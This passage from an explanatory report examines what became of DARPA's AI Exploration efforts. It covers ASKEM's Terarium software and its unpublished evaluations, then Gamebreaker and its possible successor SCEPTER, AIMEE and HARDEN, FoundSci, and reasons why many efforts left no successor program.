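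A language model can write a plausible equation that is wrong, which makes the program's other work more valuable. Once the software has stored a scientific model as a formal diagram, it can compare the model's structure with another's or test whether a result is possible. Users can check a model more reliably this way than by reading a page of generated code.

Language models also made it harder to judge what ASKEM had achieved. In July 2024, Proctor and Chabot-Couture, two researchers at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling who had no part in ASKEM, described their own assistant, which used OpenAI's models to build and run disease models. DARPA had planned to compare ASKEM's tools with manual work, but by then many scientists had a chatbot that could write code. A fairer test would have compared a modeler using Terarium with one using a general-purpose language model, but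 no such test seems to be public.

### What is known about the results

The results of DARPA's five planned evaluations do not seem to be public either. There is no published score for any of the 12 measures at the end of either phase, and no report on whether ASKEM beat the CDC's forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the program met its targets.

Uncharted lists its own study of Terarium, *Integrating Human Expertise and AI Capabilities*. According to its abstract, the study systematically evaluated whether Terarium could speed up infectious disease modeling while making it more rigorous and easier to interpret. The abstract doesn't report any time saving or the number of participants.

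The best-known outside account is a December 2025 report in *Science* on building models in days instead of weeks. If that is typical, the gain is useful but much closer to the table's 10x than to the 200x that DARPA wanted for some tasks by the end. *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (Crouch, 2025), Uncharted's own summary of the coverage, does not repeat the time saving. It quotes Pascale Proulx, a managing partner at the company, on the difficulty of presenting an extracted model so that a researcher could understand it and confirm its accuracy. GE's ASKE team had faced the same problem.

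There is even less evidence of regular use. The Pentagon's office for operational testing had good reason to follow ASKEM, because it often uses simulations to evaluate weapons and other military systems. But the short description of the program it posted in March 2023 covers ASKEM's goals and does not mention any use of its tools. No agency seems to have announced that it relies on Terarium for its decisions. By contrast, Uncharted's software for the World Modelers program had already been tested with users in Ethiopia on food security by late 2020, according to Husain.

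It is also unclear who maintains the software. DARPA ASKEM's *Terarium* code repository has been read-only since April 7, 2025, nine months before Uncharted's contract was due to end. Counting from the contract's announcement in July 2022, the repository became read-only about two months after the planned month-31 evaluation and seven months before the last planned evaluation. Uncharted may have moved development elsewhere, since it was still promoting Terarium in December 2025. The program's documentation lists a support address but no organization responsible for future versions.

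The code is available under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. A laboratory could adopt it, but would need programmers to keep it working, including whenever OpenAI changes or withdraws a model. DARPA had hoped to start a self-sustaining open-source community, but there is little public sign of one so far.

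## What became of the other AI Exploration efforts

By December 2021, a little over three years after the ASKE call, DARPA had launched nearly 30 AIE efforts. ASKE is the only one known to have been followed by a full program that DARPA or the responsible program manager describes as building on it.

One in 30 is a minimum and shouldn't be read as a success rate. Neither DARPA nor anyone outside it seems to have published a tally of which efforts led to programs, or a later count of the efforts themselves. The number of efforts has grown, because DARPA issued two more calls in May and June 2022 and at least one after its AI Forward workshops in 2023. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* mentions "more than 30 programs" on AI techniques, but that figure covers the agency's AI programs in general, so it isn't an updated count of AI Exploration efforts.

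A similar subject is weak evidence that a later program grew out of an AIE effort, because DARPA has so many AI programs that almost any effort could plausibly be matched with one. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, estimated that about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, according to the think tank CSIS's interview transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024).

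### Gamebreaker: finding the change that tips a game

In February 2020, DARPA invited teams to take part in *Gamebreaker*, which used video games as stand-ins for war. A game is balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Game companies keep it that way by trial and error, releasing a game, watching who wins, and then strengthening or weakening whatever seems unfair. Military planners want changes that give their own side an advantage, and the Gamebreaker teams were to automate the search for them.

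A team would first need software that could play its chosen game many times at a controlled level of skill. The record of each game would show what each side had, what it did and who won. The team would use these records to derive a formula for how much each weapon or tactic adds to a side's chance of winning. For example, if two equal sides each win 500 games out of 1,000, and Blue wins 620 out of 1,000 after getting a better radar, the radar is worth 12 percentage points. With a good formula, the team could look for the smallest change that would upset the balance, without replaying every possible version of the game.

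The call required teams to predict the effect of changes supplied by DARPA, such as a new weapon or rule. This would expose a method that worked only on examples its developers had picked. Each team also had to apply its method to a second game of a different type.

DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists the nine teams chosen for Gamebreaker and the games they used. Five teams used StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game already popular with AI researchers. Northrop Grumman's team planned perhaps the hardest transfer, from a detailed simulation of modern warfare to a car-racing game. Each team could receive up to $500,000 for each of two nine-month phases, so the effort could cost at most $9 million.

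Lt. Col. Dan Javorsek, Gamebreaker's program manager, hoped that a general method would carry over to the simulated war games the military uses for training. It is unclear whether any did. DARPA lists the effort as complete, but its Gamebreaker page still describes only the aims, with no results for either game and no mention of a successor.

### Did Gamebreaker lead to SCEPTER?

Gamebreaker was due to end around the start of November 2021. Seven weeks later, DARPA's *Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER) Proposers Day* (2021) invited potential bidders to an information day for a new program. SCEPTER's software is meant to devise military plans on its own and test them in simulation. Human experts then review a few of the best.

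There are good reasons to suspect a connection between Gamebreaker and SCEPTER. Both came from the Strategic Technology Office, and teams in both used strategy games to test their software. BAE Systems, a large defense company, worked on Gamebreaker with a small firm called AIMdyn, and the two companies teamed up again for SCEPTER (Davis, 2023, *BAE Systems Awarded $8.3 Million SCEPTER Contract to Develop Machine-Generated Strategy System*).

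Gamebreaker and SCEPTER deal with different problems. In the Gamebreaker call, DARPA noted that AI could already find winning strategies in games with fixed rules, and expected the same to become possible in military simulations once the simulations were good enough. It started Gamebreaker to study changing the game itself, which that work had left out. SCEPTER is much closer to the work on finding strategies, because its software agents look for surprising plans within a given scenario.

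Much of SCEPTER is about simulation speed, a side issue in Gamebreaker. A realistic battle has too many possible moves to try them all, so the teams simplify trusted military models until they run quickly. DARPA's *SCEPTER* lists speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. At the lower speed, a day of fighting takes about nine seconds to simulate.

SCEPTER is similar to Gamebreaker, but DARPA does not link them on either program's page. They also had different managers, with Aaron Kofford running SCEPTER, whereas Joshua Elliott ran both ASKE and ASKEM. BAE took part in both Gamebreaker and SCEPTER, but this is weak evidence of a link because a company of that kind could be expected to bid anyway. Charles River Analytics, which won SCEPTER contracts for both phases, was not on the Gamebreaker list. People who worked on both programs may well have applied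 lessons from Gamebreaker to SCEPTER.

As a full program, SCEPTER could fund research on a much larger scale than Gamebreaker. BAE's first-phase contract was worth $8.3 million over 18 months, more than eight times what a Gamebreaker team could receive in the same time. Charles River received $4 million for the first phase and $9.9 million for the second. Charles River says its software learned to play games lasting more than a day, with 1,000 times less training time, and produced plans that people could understand.

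### AIMEE and HARDEN, a closer match

The best candidate for a second documented successor comes from computer security. DARPA's *AIMEE* describes an AIE effort on "emergent execution", which happens when a system can run computations that its designers never intended. An attacker can combine these computations into something like a working program, which security researchers call a weird machine. AIMEE's teams were to find ways for AI to anticipate emergent execution while a system was still being designed.

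Bratus (2021), in *Hardening Development Toolchains against Emergent Execution Engines (HARDEN)*, explains the idea with a story about John Quincy Adams, who is said to have put his desk at the focal point of a curved ceiling so that he could overhear his political opponents across the room. Nobody had designed the ceiling as a listening device, but its shape made it one. Any room with the same kind of ceiling would have the same weakness, and software that different companies build to the same design can share weaknesses in a similar way.

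Sergey Bratus was the program manager for HARDEN, a full program that DARPA opened in September 2021. DARPA issued the AIMEE call between August 2019 and February 2020, judging by its number, so an 18-month effort would have finished around the time HARDEN began. DARPA's *Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines (HARDEN)* (2021) proposed to combine AI with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how software behaves. Its goal was also broader than AIMEE's, as DARPA wanted practical tools to anticipate, isolate and limit the problem throughout the software's life, instead of only at the design stage.

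AIMEE and HARDEN look like a feasibility study and the program that followed it, and they match much more closely than Gamebreaker and SCEPTER do. If DARPA or Bratus stated that HARDEN drew on AIMEE, HARDEN would be grouped with ASKEM. Without such a statement, it belongs with SCEPTER among the similar programs.

### Efforts that left little trace

Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery (FoundSci), the first call under the August 2023 announcement, took up the most ambitious idea in the ASKE call, that software might form and test its own hypotheses.

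An AI system for science needs some built-in assumptions about its subject, such as the electrochemical properties that a valid protein must have. Experts usually write these in by hand, which DARPA identified as an obstacle because it is slow and limits what the system can come up with. FoundSci's teams were to build an "autonomous scientist" that would find suitable assumptions by itself, propose hypotheses and experiments, and refine its ideas. It would also track its own uncertainty and use that to decide what to learn next.

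DARPA lists FoundSci as complete, but its page gives no results, teams or successor. The page doesn't show whether any team's software proposed an idea that a human scientist found worth testing.

There tends to be little public information about AIE efforts after the first few months. Intelligence Community News, a trade site that covers government contracts, has 14 items filed under AIE from 2020 to 2022. Thirteen announce a call or a new version of the scheme, one reports that a company had won an award, and none reports a result. The calls included In-Pixel Intelligent Processing in May 2021 and Enabling Confidence in June 2022. If DARPA kept to its usual schedule, both efforts had finished by spring 2024.

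Like Enabling Confidence, the AI Quantified (AIQ) program concerns how far people can rely on machine learning, but DARPA's description of AIQ's technical work names no AIE effort. DARPA opened the program with *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) to find out whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. For individual problems, a team's method has to predict a model's test score to within 5%. To show that this might be possible, DARPA cites recent academic papers on subjects such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Published research, which DARPA doesn't have to pay for, can evidently serve the same purpose as a small feasibility study.

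### Why an effort may have no successor

Some AIE efforts may have ended because companies did the work first. At an information day around late 2023, officials from DARPA's Information Innovation Office said they tried to avoid work that companies were going to do anyway. For example, they had no plans to work on language models that also handle images and sound, because they expected companies to build those soon. They also said that if outside progress overtook one of their programs, they would stop it and do something else. They were talking about full programs, but the same reasoning could easily end an AIE effort. FoundSci is a plausible case, since the leading AI companies are pursuing the same goal with far more money.

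The program manager may also have left. "Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Turek said in the 2024 interview, and an 18-month effort takes up a large part of a manager's term. If the effort begins late in that term, the person who understands the results best may leave before anyone can propose a program. A new manager could adopt the idea, but would probably have ideas of their own.

Some work may continue where outsiders cannot easily see it. Managers in any of DARPA's six technical offices could use a method from an AIE effort in a larger program without mentioning where it came from. The work may also become secret. DARPA planned to classify SCEPTER's second phase, including the instructions for proposals, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements*. If an AIE effort led to a program that was secret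 from the start, there might be no public sign of it.

Managers also do not always need a preliminary study. DARPA has long paid for small studies, known as seedlings, that managers use to explore an idea before proposing a program. At the same information day, an official complained that a new manager with a brilliant idea could spend a year on a seedling when in many cases it wasn't necessary. The office wanted "messier, earlier, half-baked new starts", followed by more money for the ones that worked. An agency with this approach will open many programs that have no AIE effort behind them, and it may run some feasibility tests inside programs instead of before them.

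Finally, some efforts may have shown that a full program was not warranted. In the announcement that credited ASKE with leading to ASKEM, DARPA added that AIE efforts also show where other fields need to advance before the agency commits to something larger. By that reasoning, an effort can be worth funding even if no larger program follows.

The sums involved make this reasonable. If DARPA had stopped all nine Gamebreaker teams after the first phase, it would have spent at most $4.5 million. It planned to spend $39 million on SCEPTER, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses*. Avoiding one unpromising program of that size would pay for eight such tests. But DARPA saves money only if it would otherwise have funded the program, and it gives no example of an effort that led it to decide against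 one.
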